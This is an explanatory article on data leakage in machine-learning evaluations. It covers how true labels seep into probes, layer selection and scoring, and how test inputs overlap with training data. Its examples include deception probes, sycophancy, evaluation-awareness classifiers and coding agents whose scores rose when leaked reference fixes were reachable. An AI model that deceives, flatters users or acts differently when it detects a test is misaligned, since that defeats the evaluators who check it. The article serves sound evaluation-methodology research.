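# Data leakage in model evaluations: probes that are given the true answer, and test inputs repeated in training

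## What counts as leakage in an evaluation?

In machine learning, leakage means using information to build or score a model that would not legitimately be available when the model makes its prediction. Leakage usually raises the score, which misleads anyone who uses it to predict how the model will do on new cases. Among the many forms of leakage, the true answer to a test item can influence what the measuring procedure reads, how someone selects the procedure or how it scores, and the same input can appear in both the training data and the test data.

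### Training, validation and test data

A supervised model learns from examples that pair an input with its correct answer, the label. A spam filter, for example, learns from e-mails that people have marked as spam or ordinary mail. Its accuracy on those same e-mails means little, because a program that only stored them could reproduce every label and still be useless on new ones. Practitioners therefore keep some examples out of training and use them to test the model. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends.

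The data are usually split into three parts. Training data set the model's parameters. Validation data are used to compare candidates, such as different learning methods or different settings of one method. Test data are used only to measure the winning candidate. In the procedure described in *Statistical Machine Learning*, a university lecture course (Lampert, 2018), the evaluator puts the test data away without looking at them, fits every candidate on the training data, picks the one with the best validation score, and only then applies it to the test data. One of Lampert's suggested divisions is 70 per cent training, 10 per cent validation and 20 per cent test. The test data should be used only once, because any decision based on them makes them, in effect, more training data.

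The quantity of interest is the model's expected error on new cases,

R(f) = E[ ℓ(Y, f(X)) ],

where f is the model, (X, Y) is a fresh case with its label, and the loss ℓ is, say, 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Nobody can compute R(f) directly, because nobody knows the full distribution of cases. The test error replaces it with an average over m held-out cases:

R̂(f) = (1/m) Σᵢ ℓ(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)).

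Lampert proves that R̂(f) is an unbiased estimate of R(f), meaning that it is right on average, under two assumptions. The test cases must be independent draws from the distribution of interest, and the choice of f must be independent of them. If f is fixed beforehand, each test case is a fresh case for f, so each term in the sum has expected value R(f), and so does the average. If f already reflects the test cases, they are no longer fresh, and the terms need not have that expected value.

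The measured error rate still varies by chance. Under a bound that Lampert says can be improved, the rate measured on 1,000 test cases is within five percentage points of the true rate with 90 per cent certainty, and with 100,000 cases it is within half a point. Adding cases reduces only this random error. If leakage has broken one of the assumptions, a larger test set gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

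### Probes and probing classifiers

A probe is any procedure that measures something about a trained model by giving it test items or reading its internal state. For example, a probe might give a language model 200 arithmetic questions and count the correct answers.

Probing is a more specialised kind of evaluation. A probing classifier is a small model that learns to predict some property from another model's activations, the numbers computed in that model's intermediate layers. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) gives the example of a network that judges whether a text is positive or negative. A researcher runs sentences through the network, records its activations, and trains a classifier to predict from them each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb. If the classifier does well on sentences it did not train on, the researcher concludes that the activations carry grammatical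 information, although nobody trained the network on grammar.

In Belinkov's notation, a probing result depends on the original model f and its training dataset, and on the probing classifier g and a second dataset labeled for the property being probed. Even if the second dataset is split cleanly into training and test sets, the original model may have been trained on the test sentences.

### Legitimacy depends on the claim

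The usual definition of leakage goes back to *Leakage in data mining* (Kaufman, Rosset and colleagues, 2012), written after controversies over several public prediction contests. The paper defines leakage as the introduction of information about the target (the quantity to predict) "that should not be legitimately available to mine from". To remedy it, the paper proposes a discipline for managing data, followed by what it calls a learn-predict separation, in which the modeller learns only from information that is legitimate for the prediction task and keeps learning separate from prediction.

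In the Data Skeptic interview *Predictive Models on Random Data*, Claudia Perlich, one of the paper's authors, illustrated the problem with research at Amazon on which customers might buy jewellery. The researchers labelled everyone who had bought jewellery as positive and used spending in all other categories as input. In the model, people who had spent nothing elsewhere were extremely likely to be jewellery buyers. This was true but useless for prediction, because customers enter the database only by buying something, so those with no other purchases must have bought jewellery. The pattern disappears when the modeller uses time stamps to predict purchases after a given day from purchases up to that day. An ordinary held-out test would not have exposed the error, because the test customers came from the same database.

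"Legitimately" is the difficult word in the definition. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, point to a study that predicted hypertension and included the use of anti-hypertensive drugs among its inputs. That information would not exist yet for a new patient with no diagnosis. The same column would be fair evidence if the task were to fill in missing diagnosis codes in old hospital records. *Don't Push the Button!* (2024) makes the general point that a dataset can be affected by leakage for one task and valid for another.

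Whether a feature counts as leakage can depend on the model's intended use, as Perlich's best-known case shows. In a contest run by Siemens Medical, teams had to identify breast cancer from 127 numerical features of medical images. Perlich's team noticed that adding the patient's identification number, which was supposedly random, improved the model by about 30 per cent. The numbers fell into four ranges. Around 30 per cent of patients in the lowest range had cancer and none in the highest did, compared with 6 per cent overall. The organisers had pooled data from four places, including a screening facility and a treatment facility, and the number revealed which place a patient came from. Removing it would not have fixed the problem, because each scanner had its own grey-scale calibration, so the images also revealed the place. Such a model is unreliable at any other hospital, but Perlich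 remarked that for use within the four places, the modeller should perhaps have included the location explicitly.

An input can be legitimate even if it helps to define the label. Doctors diagnose some illnesses by a consensus definition based on physiological measurements, and *Validity problems in clinical machine learning by indirect data labeling* (2023) accepts those measurements as legitimate inputs. The paper still finds fault with using them both as inputs and, indirectly, to produce the label, but it classifies this as a validity problem rather than leakage, because a leaking feature would be illegitimate in itself.

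Researchers may also allow extra information if they change their claim to match. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) discusses domain generalisation, in which a model must handle a kind of data that was absent during development. Developers who have information about that kind of data are working in a new setting and can no longer compare their results with those of methods that lacked it.

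### The clean condition

For a given claim, a simple condition separates a clean prediction from a leaking one. Let xᵢ be the permitted input for test item i, yᵢ its true label, ŷᵢ the prediction, and T the training data, including any validation data. Let h stand for the whole procedure that leads to a prediction, with every step of preparation, fitting and selection. The prediction is clean when

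ŷᵢ = h(xᵢ, T), where T contains no record of test item i.

In words, the prediction for a test item is a function of its permitted input and the training data only. Changing the true label of item i must therefore leave the prediction unchanged:

ŷᵢ (when yᵢ = a) = ŷᵢ (when yᵢ = b), for any two labels a and b.

*Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (Sharma, 2026) describes the same arrangement as a procedure. The evaluator builds every learned transformation and the predictor from what the training part permits, then applies them to the test part without updating them. The evaluation should use the true label yᵢ only in the final comparison with the prediction ŷᵢ. If the prediction involves chance, as when a language model samples its answers, the condition applies with the random numbers held fixed.

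Oracle conditioning breaks the condition by making the prediction depend on the label. An oracle is a source of the true answer, such as the file of test labels or the real state of a simulator, and conditioning on it turns the procedure into h(xᵢ, T, yᵢ). Suppose a researcher trains a probing classifier to tell true statements from false ones, and a script puts the word "correct" or "incorrect" in front of each statement according to its label. The activations then contain the answer, and swapping the label changes the prediction. The dependence can also be less direct. If the researcher tries the classifier on thirty layers of the network and reports the layer with the best test accuracy, a change in yᵢ can change which layer is reported, and therefore the prediction for item i. Lampert's second assumption rules out this dependence.

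Grynets, Fedorchuk and Lyashkevych (2026), in *Leakage-Resistant Evaluation of AI-Generated Database Specifications in Specification-Driven Migration*, found leakage in their own benchmark, which tests whether language models can find defects in descriptions of database code. The record identifiers revealed the labels, because they contained a marker for "clean" if the record was sound and named the exact defect if it was not. The team stopped sending identifiers to the models and added a test that rewrites all labels and checks that the models' outputs stay byte-for-byte identical.

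Exact-input overlap breaks the condition because the training set T contains xᵢ, often with yᵢ, even though the procedure may still have the form h(xᵢ, T). Suppose a program stores its training examples and guesses at random on everything else. If 40 of 200 yes-or-no test questions also occur in its training data with their answers, it will get those 40 right and about half of the other 160, for a score of about 60 per cent. On new questions it would score about 50 per cent. Changing the labels only in the test file would not reveal the problem, because the program uses the stored copy. The label has to be changed in every copy of the item. If the training data contain the question without its answer, changing the label has no effect, but the item is still not a new case. The condition therefore excludes any record of the item, with or without its label.

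A clean prediction must stay the same when the label is changed, but a prediction can meet this condition and still rely on leaked information. In the hypertension study, changing the recorded diagnosis would not change the prediction, because the drug column would stay the same. That column already contained the answer, since the doctor had prescribed the drug after making the diagnosis. The formula depends on the word "permitted", and which inputs are permitted depends only on the claim that the evaluation is meant to support.

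### Related terms

"Oracle-conditioned probe" is a descriptive phrase, not the name of an established method, for a probe that the true answer has influenced in this way. Papers describe similar faults as target leakage or label leakage, and "oracle selection" commonly means choosing a model or setting by consulting the true answers. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) uses "label leakage" more narrowly, for a fault in methods that select the inputs that matter for each prediction. The fault occurs when the choice of inputs itself gives information about the label. The paper distinguishes this from data leakage as Kaufman and colleagues understand it.

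In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) train a language model, which they call an "activation oracle", to answer plain-language questions about another model's activations. They insert the activations into the oracle's prompt and ask, for example, what secret word the other model is hiding. Despite the name, the oracle has no special access to the truth, and its answers can be wrong. It is a probe, and as with any other probe, its evaluation may or may not have leakage. In their secret-keeping tests, Karvonen and colleagues took the activations from prompts that did not mention the secret.

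### How widespread leakage is

Kapoor and Narayanan sort leakage into eight types and provide a reporting sheet for authors. They collected reviews in which researchers had documented errors in their own fields. Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* has a running list of these reviews and the faults each one found. The table shows the eight types beside the two routes and how many of the 41 listed reviews mention each type, though many reviews mention several.

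| Type of leakage | What goes wrong | Reviews | Relation to the two routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test set | The model's score comes from its own training data | 14 | Overlap in its extreme form |
| Joint pre-processing | Steps such as filling in missing values use training and test data together | 10 | Overlap, if copying of records precedes the split |
| Joint feature selection | Test data help to decide which inputs the model uses | 9 | Oracle conditioning, through selection |
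| Duplicates | The same record occurs in training and test data | 4 | Exact-input overlap |
| Illegitimate features | An input stands in for the answer | 7 | Oracle conditioning, through what the model reads |
| Temporal leakage | The model learns from data later than the test data | 4 | Neither as such |
| Non-independence | Training and test records share a source, such as one patient | 11 | Close to overlap, with related records in place of identical ones |
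| Sampling bias | The test data do not represent the cases in the claim | 6 | Neither |

Sampling bias fits the older definition less well, since it can occur without any forbidden information reaching the model. Kapoor and Narayanan include it because it has the same cause, a spurious link between inputs and outcome, and the same effect, an overestimate of performance. They also say that whether dependence between training and test data counts as leakage depends on the claim being made. Testing on images from patients who already appear in the training data is leakage if the claim concerns new patients, but not if it concerns a population with the same dependence. The same reasoning applies to repeated inputs. A search engine regularly receives the same queries, so a test of its everyday accuracy can properly include repeats.

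In 2023, Kapoor and Narayanan counted 22 reviews from 17 fields that had found leakage, affecting 294 papers in total. By May 2024 the count was 41 reviews from 30 fields, affecting 648 papers. They call the original count a lower bound for two reasons. Fields use different names for these errors, which makes a systematic search hard, and most reviews examined only the text of papers, not their code or data. Reading only the text probably misses duplicates more often than most other faults.

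The count doesn't show how common leakage is in published work as a whole, because the shares vary widely between reviews. In a review of legal prediction, 156 of 171 papers had pitfalls, compared with 18 of 122 in a review of neuroimaging. The list also covers research that uses machine learning to support scientific claims, so it doesn't give a rate for the benchmarks developers use to compare language models.

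## How does the true answer get into what a probe reads?

The condition for a clean prediction, ŷᵢ = h(xᵢ, T), takes the permitted input xᵢ as given. In a real experiment somebody has to build it. For a probing classifier, that means choosing a text, running it through the model and deciding which of the resulting activations to keep. Let sᵢ be the raw material of test item i, such as a question and the model's reply, and let g be the preparation. A clean input has the form

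xᵢ = g(sᵢ),

and a leaking one has the form

xᵢ = g(sᵢ, yᵢ).

The classifier may be the same in both cases. The error is in g, which is often a few lines of preprocessing described in an appendix.

### The answer decides where the probe reads

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes separate activations for each token at each layer. A 100-token reply from a 32-layer model therefore produces 3,200 sets of activations that a probe could read. Researchers who build hallucination detectors, which are classifiers that predict whether a reply is wrong, often use the last token of the reply because its activations can draw on everything before it.

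In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) had four models of seven or eight billion parameters answer questions from ten datasets in free text. They marked each reply as correct or wrong and trained classifiers on the activations at different positions. The classifiers worked best at the "exact answer tokens", the part of a reply that would change its correctness if altered. In a reply saying that the capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city, the exact answer tokens are "Hartford".

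Detection was measured by AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen positive item above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance. For Mistral-7b-instruct on trivia questions, AUROC was 0.71 at the last token and 0.85 at the exact answer. On maths problems, it rose from 0.74 to 0.92. The gain was smaller for Llama3-8b-instruct on trivia, from 0.81 to 0.83.

Before a probe can read at "Hartford", a script must find that word in the reply. For open-ended questions, Orgad and colleagues' script searches the reply for the true answer. If the search fails, they give a second language model the question and the reply and ask it to extract the short answer. They allow it up to five attempts and drop the question if none gives a valid result.

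In this procedure, the true answer both sets the position directly and determines which method finds the position. A reply generally counts as correct if it contains the true answer, so string matching locates the answer in most correct replies and a language model locates it in most wrong ones. If the language model tends to include one word too many, the classifier could learn to recognise that pattern and score well without detecting anything about truth.

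That fault is possible, but some results suggest it cannot explain the whole gain. The Winobias dataset asks which of two professions a pronoun refers to, so a script can look for both professions without knowing which is right. For Mistral-7b-instruct, the AUROC on Winobias still rose from 0.82 to 0.92. Orgad and colleagues also dropped the failed extractions to keep invalid answers from coinciding with wrong ones.

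Even if the classifier learned nothing improper, nobody could deploy the procedure as it stands, because it needs the true answer. In use, a detector is applied to replies whose correctness is unknown. If the true answer were available, comparing it with the reply would show whether the reply was correct, without any need for activations. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, call this a "chicken-and-egg problem" and point out that extracting answers with a second language model requires more computation.

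They instead have the probe read the activations at the end of the first sentence, since models often state the answer early. A simple scanner can find this point without the true answer or another model, by looking for the first full stop that isn't part of a decimal number, an abbreviation or initials. Averaged over five question-answering datasets, moving from the last token to the end of the first sentence raised AUROC from 0.725 to 0.875 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 0.853 to 0.869 for Mistral-7B-Instruct. In both comparisons, a rule based on the geometry of the activations chose the layer without using labels.

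The gap between the two models arises because Mistral usually stops after one sentence, so the two positions nearly coincide, while Llama tends to continue until it reaches the length limit. Llama's extra text is often repetitive and can contradict its first answer. When asked whether two film-makers had the same nationality, it began with "No" and ended by concluding that the answer was yes. Much of the improvement therefore comes from cutting off this extra text. Wang and colleagues compared their position with the last token, not with the exact answer tokens, and their models, datasets and classifiers differ from the earlier ones. It is still unknown how much of the exact-answer advantage remains under a rule that doesn't use the true answer.

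Exact-answer reading has a good defence. Orgad and colleagues say that a language model could extract every answer, right or wrong, and that they mixed the two methods to save effort. In a trial on 1,000 trivia samples, the four models extracted the answers from their own replies with success rates of 95 to 99 per cent, though the trial gives no AUROC for a detector built that way. They also describe their main aim as analysing what can be gained from these locations. The claim that information about correctness is concentrated at the answer tokens is about the inside of the model, so a researcher may use the true answer to find those tokens. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) uses exact tokens this way to study where such signals arise, and repeats the experiments at other tokens to check that the conclusions hold.

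It would be a different claim to say that a detector catches errors with an AUROC of 0.85 for people who don't know the answers.

That claim requires a reading position that the detector can find by itself. Even the claim about location requires using the same rule to find the position in right and wrong replies, because otherwise the comparison partly reflects the difference between two rules.

### The surrounding text states the label

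The activations at a token depend on the text before it. If that text states the label, the activations at every later token can contain the label, so moving the probe to another later token does not prevent the leak.

Deception probes show the difficulty well because their training labels are instructions. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) builds on a method that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced in 2025. The researcher feeds the model a short factual statement as if the model had written it, preceded by an instruction to pretend to be either an honest person or a deceptive one. A classifier then learns to predict which instruction was used from the model's activations over the statement. Each statement appears with both instructions, so its wording cannot reveal the label.

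The recipe leaves out the last five tokens of each statement. Some training statements are true and others are false, and the final words usually determine which. After "The blue whale is the", for example, the next word might be "largest" or "smallest". A classifier trained on the full statement could learn to detect whether it is true instead of detecting an intention to deceive. Pairing each statement with both instructions already balances truth and falsehood across the two classes. Cutting off the ending also removes subtler cues, such as the effect of a false ending that conflicts with an instruction to be honest.

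The cut leaves the instruction in the context, so a classifier can succeed in training by recognising that a prompt about deception came earlier. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on the model Gemma 2 9B with different instructions, facts, layers and token selections. The choice of instruction pair explained 70.6 per cent of the variation in performance, against 2.7 per cent for the layer and 2.5 per cent for the set of facts. On the larger Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction pair explained 71.0 per cent. The researchers conclude that the probes capture deceptive intent rather than particular content, but the same figures would appear if the probes responded largely to the wording of the instructions.

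They then tested the probes on ten datasets in which the model had written its own replies. The probe with the standard instructions reached an average AUROC of 0.689. It scored 0.984 on a game in which the prompt explicitly tells the model to lie, but 0.374, worse than chance, on a set of known facts from the MASK benchmark, where the prompt pressures the model to lie. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that explicit lies may be easier to detect, but a probe that mostly recognised instructions to deceive would also produce this pattern. A researcher would need cases with the same text but different internal states to separate these explanations.

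Tests in 2026 of activation oracles, the question-answering models of Karvonen and colleagues, included such cases. The oracles are trained partly to predict the text before or after a token from the activation at that token. This makes them good at recovering nearby text, which is called text inversion. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, name this ability as a reason the oracles are hard to evaluate. If a passage mentions modular arithmetic and the oracle reports that the model is uncertain about modular arithmetic, the oracle may only have decoded the passage, which anyone could have read directly.

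*Current activation oracles are hard to use* describes three tasks in which recovering the text does not help. In one, Qwen3 32B had to answer an arithmetic problem without writing out its reasoning. The oracle received activations from the markers just before the reply and was asked for the number that would follow. It repeatedly gave "the number 10" or "value of 12", whether the true result was −8369 or 138. The experimenters did not check whether the right number ranked high among the oracle's other candidates, so the oracle may still have had some information about the answer.

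Another task concerned sycophancy, which here means changing an answer to suit the user. The experimenters chose moral dilemmas on which a hint about the user's preference reliably flipped the model's answer, while its written reasoning defended the new answer without mentioning the user. Given activations from the whole reply, the oracle distinguished flipped from unflipped cases with an AUROC of 0.60 on ten prompts with the hint and ten without. An ordinary probing classifier reached 0.77 on the same activations, but the experimenters scored it on its own training data, so the comparison does not show how much information the oracle missed.

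The most informative task used puzzles with a missing fact. For example, a question about a swimming pool gave either its length and width or only its floor area. The experimenters collected 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", from the model's reasoning and asked the oracle whether the model lacked information. There were three conditions:

| Puzzle | Phrase that the oracle reads | Oracle reports missing information |
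|---|---|---|
| Complete | From the model's own reasoning | 59% |
| Incomplete | From the model's own reasoning | 78% |
| Incomplete | Copied from the complete case | 57% |

The 19-point difference between the first two rows disappeared once the words were the same, so it doesn't show that the oracle detects confusion, even weakly. In the third row, the model is working on an incomplete puzzle, but the phrase matches the one from the complete puzzle word for word, and the oracle gave the same verdict in 53 of 54 cases. It never identified the missing fact.

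Another experiment tested whether the oracle could explain why a model that is reasoning step by step suddenly turns back to check something. About 10 per cent of the oracle's explanations over 2,300 such moments were correct and specific. This fell to about 5 per cent after the experimenters removed explanations that a language model could produce from the preceding text alone. In 15 cases, they then edited the earlier reasoning to give the model a different reason to turn back, without changing the tokens that the oracle read. The oracle updated its explanation correctly in eight cases, each time repeating a keyword from just before those tokens.

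The answer can also come from the oracle itself, which is a capable language model with its own knowledge. In tests on politically censored facts, an oracle answered at least as well without any activations as with them. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, the conference abstract of the same work, recommends running the oracle without activations, a form of null control, as a standard check.

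These results come from particular released oracles, and not all of them were negative. The oracles detected a slight artificial shift in the model's activations before it became visible in the text. They also chose the right reason for turning back in 66 per cent of multiple-choice questions, against 47 per cent for a language model that saw only the text. There were only 15 questions, so the difference is about three answers. Bauer and colleagues have since improved the training, which they say made the oracles marginally more capable, and published a set of evaluations for later versions.

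### The format coincides with the label

The layout of a prompt can also reveal the label to a probe, even if no word states it. Several research groups have used probes to study evaluation awareness, a language model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use, because a model that recognises tests might behave differently in them. These probes usually learn to distinguish benchmark questions from messages people have typed to a chatbot. Benchmark questions tend to have a rigid layout, such as four lettered options, and chat messages rarely do. A probe that detects lettered options will therefore appear to detect evaluation awareness.

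Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated layout (benchmark-style or casual) from context (evaluation or deployment) by building prompts for all four combinations. The benchmark-style evaluation prompts came from three well-known tests of knowledge and mathematics, and the casual evaluation prompts were opening turns from MuTual, a dialogue-reasoning dataset. The casual deployment prompts were opening messages from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. Benchmark-style deployment prompts did not exist, so Devbunova had a language model rewrite suitable ShareGPT messages as benchmark questions.

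Length could also have distinguished the two kinds of prompt, since the benchmark prompts had a median of 248 characters and the chat messages 113. Devbunova sampled the chat messages to match the lengths of the benchmark prompts, which left 1,076 of each. The classifiers read the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the last token of the prompt. The table shows the share of each kind of prompt that they classified as evaluation at one representative layer.

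| Training data | Benchmark-style evaluation | Casual evaluation | Casual deployment | Benchmark-style deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions against chat messages | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four combinations | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

When trained on the usual data, the classifier classified prompts by their layout. It misclassified 94.5 per cent of the deployment prompts in benchmark style and missed every casual evaluation prompt. Results at other layers were almost identical. Rewriting chat messages in a formal, academic tone without changing their layout had almost no effect, so the cue was the layout rather than the tone.

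As with the hypertension drugs, swapping the recorded labels would not have exposed this problem. Layout is fair evidence that a classifier recognises benchmark questions, but not that the model represents being evaluated.

The study had its own answer leak, because the rewriting model sometimes filled in an "Answer:" field or supplied parts of a solution. The classifier labelled 55 to 70 per cent of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluation before Devbunova removed this material, and 94 to 95 per cent afterwards. The leaked answers had unexpectedly made the prompts look less like benchmark questions, which hid part of the effect under study.

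Training on all four combinations removed the link between layout and label, and the error on benchmark-style deployment prompts fell to 7.2 per cent. Devbunova takes this as a sign that a classifier can learn the context once the format no longer reveals it, but I think the drop supports a weaker conclusion.

The test prompts came from the same four sources as the training prompts, so the classifier could have learned to recognise the sources, for instance by the typical openings of MuTual dialogues. The classifier also labelled all 920 prompts from the safety benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench as deployment, although those prompts exist to test models. A classifier with a general concept of evaluation should have flagged some of them. Devbunova notes that the study covers only one model and linear classifiers, that some of the datasets are stand-ins, and that evaluation awareness may still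 exist. The study gives stronger evidence that the usual training data fails than that evaluation awareness is absent.

### The answer is within reach during the test

When the test item goes to an agent, a language model that can run commands or search the web, the input includes everything the agent can open. A web page may reprint the question with its answer, or a code repository may contain the solution. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) measured the effect of a repository leak. In this benchmark, an agent receives a software repository as it stood before a repair and has to fix the reported problem. The repositories for languages other than Python also contained their later history, including the reference repairs, which an agent could find through identifiers in the task description. The benchmark's developers removed the later history and ran eight models on the same 300 tasks again. None scored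 higher. Opus 4.7 lost 8.0 percentage points, or 24 tasks, while Kimi 2.6 lost 5.0 points and Qwen 3.6-flash lost 2.0. Each figure comes from a single run, so a two-point loss could be chance, but chance does not easily explain why none of the eight models improved. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) found a similar leak in the public version of another coding benchmark, SWE-Bench-Pro, and estimated that it inflated the affected models' scores by up to 6.9 per cent.

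### One item, field by field

Suppose a researcher wants to claim that a hallucination detector flags wrong replies to trivia questions without anyone looking up the answer. One test question is "Who composed *Fidelio*?" The model replies, "Beethoven composed *Fidelio*. Mozart had died by then." The recorded answer is Beethoven, so the reply's label is "correct". The table lists what a careless researcher might pass to the probe.

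| Field | Value for this item | Permitted? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | "Who composed *Fidelio*?" | Yes | It is available before anyone knows the answer |
| Reply | Both sentences | Yes | The detector runs after the model has replied |
| Activations at the end of the first sentence | The full stop after "*Fidelio*" | Yes | A punctuation rule finds the place |
| Activations at the recorded answer | "Beethoven" | No | The script needs the true answer to find the place |
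| Instruction before the question | "Answer truthfully", where items labelled wrong have "Answer falsely" | No | The instruction states the label |
| Layout of the reply | Plain text, where items labelled wrong have a bulleted list | No | The layout coincides with the label |
| Web page opened during the test | A quiz site with the question and its answer | No | The claim excludes looking up the answer |
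| Correctness mark | "Correct" | No | Only the final scoring may use it |

If the recorded answer is changed to Mozart but the question and the reply stay the same, a script that searches for the recorded answer moves to the second sentence and passes different activations to the probe. The punctuation rule still stops after "*Fidelio*". The layout also stays the same if it came with the source file, so the researcher has to find a fault in the layout by comparing correct and wrong items. Using the activations at "Beethoven" would be acceptable if the claim were only about where in a reply the model carries information on correctness, and if the same rule located the answer in wrong replies.

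## How does the true answer get into model selection and scoring?

Labels can leak into a probe's score even when the probe reads only permitted inputs. After the probe has made its predictions, somebody may use the labels to choose which of several results to report, or a scoring program may use them to correct the predictions before grading them.

### The best of many layers

Take k candidate procedures h₁, …, hₖ, each of them clean. They may be probing classifiers on different layers of a network, or one classifier with different thresholds, a threshold being the score above which it answers "yes". They may also be different checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, or different hyperparameters, the settings that somebody fixes before training starts. The researcher measures every candidate on the m test items and reports the best one:

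ĵ = the j that maximises (1/m) Σᵢ 1[hⱼ(xᵢ, T) = yᵢ],

where the bracket is worth 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Any test label can change ĵ, and with it the reported prediction.

To see how much this can add, suppose that a model has 80 layers and none of them carries any information about the property. On 100 test items, half of them positive, each classifier gets 50 right on average, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5 items, or 0.05 in accuracy. If the layers err independently, their accuracies behave like 80 draws from a normal distribution, and the largest of 80 such draws lies on average 2.43 standard deviations above the mean. The best layer is therefore expected to score

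0.5 + 2.43 × 0.05 ≈ 0.62.

There is a 90 per cent chance that at least one layer gets 60 or more items right. For a single layer chosen in advance, the chance is about 3 per cent, so a reader who hears only about the best-scoring layer will probably take its result for a real finding.

Real layers aren't independent, because each one builds on the output of the one before. In a simple model where every pair of layers has correlation ρ, the best layer's excess over 0.5 is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). The best layer scores about 0.56 at ρ = 0.75 and about 0.54 at ρ = 0.9.

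Smaller choices also inflate the score. A direction in a model's activations doesn't show which end means "true", and a researcher who picks the sign by looking at the test score can never report less than 0.5. With one chance-level classifier and 100 items, picking the sign this way gives an average score of 0.54. Also choosing the best of 80 independent layers raises the average to about 0.63.

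This kind of inflation shrinks as the test set grows, because it comes from random error. With 10,000 items, the best of the 80 layers would score only about 0.51. The inflation also shrinks if one candidate is much better than the rest. A layer with a true accuracy of 0.8 would be selected almost every time on 100 items, and its score would be nearly unbiased.

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, trained classifiers to distinguish test prompts from those in ordinary use. They trained one for each of six datasets at each of the 80 layers of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, 480 in all. For each dataset, they kept the layer with the highest AUROC on one collection of prompts and reported the AUROC on that same collection. The two best classifiers reached 0.829 and 0.816.

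Luck in choosing the layer can't explain those two figures. By the same arithmetic, the best of 80 independent chance-level layers would have an expected AUROC of about 0.64 on 100 balanced items, and less on a larger set. The four best classifiers also came from layers 23 and 24, whereas layers that scored best by luck would be scattered across the network. Luck could explain the weakest of the six, which came from layer 71 and had an AUROC of 0.642, if it was scored on as few as 100 items.

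As a control, Nguyen and colleagues tested random classifiers at the layer they had already chosen and got 0.517. This doesn't show how much choosing among 80 layers raised their own score, because they didn't repeat that choice for the random classifiers. Their results on other collections of prompts are better evidence, because they used those prompts to choose neither the layer nor the threshold.

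### Genes chosen before cross-validation

Biologists ran into this problem around 2000, when they began to classify tumours by the activity of thousands of genes measured in a few dozen tissue samples. They had too few samples for a separate test set, so they used cross-validation. They divided the samples into parts, left out each part in turn, trained on the rest and averaged the errors on the parts left out. Several groups reported classifiers that used two or three genes and made almost no errors.

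Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, traced these results to the groups selecting genes using all the samples and cross-validating only afterwards. The samples left out of training had therefore already influenced which genes the classifier would use. With 2,000 genes and 62 colon samples, some genes will separate tumours from normal tissue by chance, and this selection method picks those genes.

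Ambroise and McLachlan repeated the gene selection in every round of cross-validation, using only the samples that were not held out. On the colon data, the old procedure had given an error of 6.5 per cent with three genes. The corrected error was about 15 per cent when the classifier used more than seven genes. On a leukaemia dataset, the correction raised the error from zero to about 5 per cent.

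Researchers took years to adopt the correction. In 2006, *A comparison of univariate and multivariate gene selection techniques* still cited nine publications with the fault. It also described a milder form, in which researchers search for candidate gene sets on the training data only, but then use the validation score both to pick the best set and to report its performance. Choosing the best layer by its score and then reporting that score is the same mistake.

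Boulesteix and Strobl (2009), in *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation*, wrote that most recent studies selected genes properly. They examined instead the choice among classification methods, which often goes unreported. They ran 124 variants of ten common methods, with various settings and gene counts, on real gene data with the class labels shuffled, so there was nothing to learn. The lowest error among the 124 variants had a median of 31 per cent on the colon data and 41 per cent on data from a prostate cancer study.

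The colon figure looks worse than it is, because 40 of the 62 samples are tumours. A program that always answered "tumour" would be wrong 35 per cent of the time, and picking the best of 124 variants improved on that by about four points. The variants used the same data and often the same genes, so they were far from 124 independent attempts. Boulesteix and Strobl still consider it unacceptable to present only the best result, and they cite earlier advice to report every algorithm tried. Researchers who want a single figure can choose the variant using an inner round of validation that excludes the outer test data.

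### Choosing with the test domain

In domain generalisation, the test domain, such as a new hospital, has to be absent during development. This makes model selection difficult even for a careful researcher, because validation data from the training hospitals may favour the wrong model, and validation data from the new hospital shouldn't be available.

In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) pointed out that researchers selected models in different ways and rarely reported which, and they described three methods. The first validates on held-out data pooled from all the training domains, and the second sets aside a whole training domain for validation. The third, "oracle" selection, validates on data that follow the distribution of the test domain. They limited it to 20 queries per algorithm, one for each combination of hyperparameters, with no choice among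 checkpoints. They still don't consider it a valid way to run a benchmark, because it requires access to the test domain.

Colored MNIST is a standard test of domain generalization, made of handwritten digits whose colour correlates with the label in training but is misleading in the test. Special algorithms had seemed to do much better on it than ordinary training. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) reports Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's finding that most of those gains vanish when the test environment plays no part in model selection. The clinical study therefore compared selecting models on the training hospitals with selecting them on a separate validation environment that was used for neither training nor testing.

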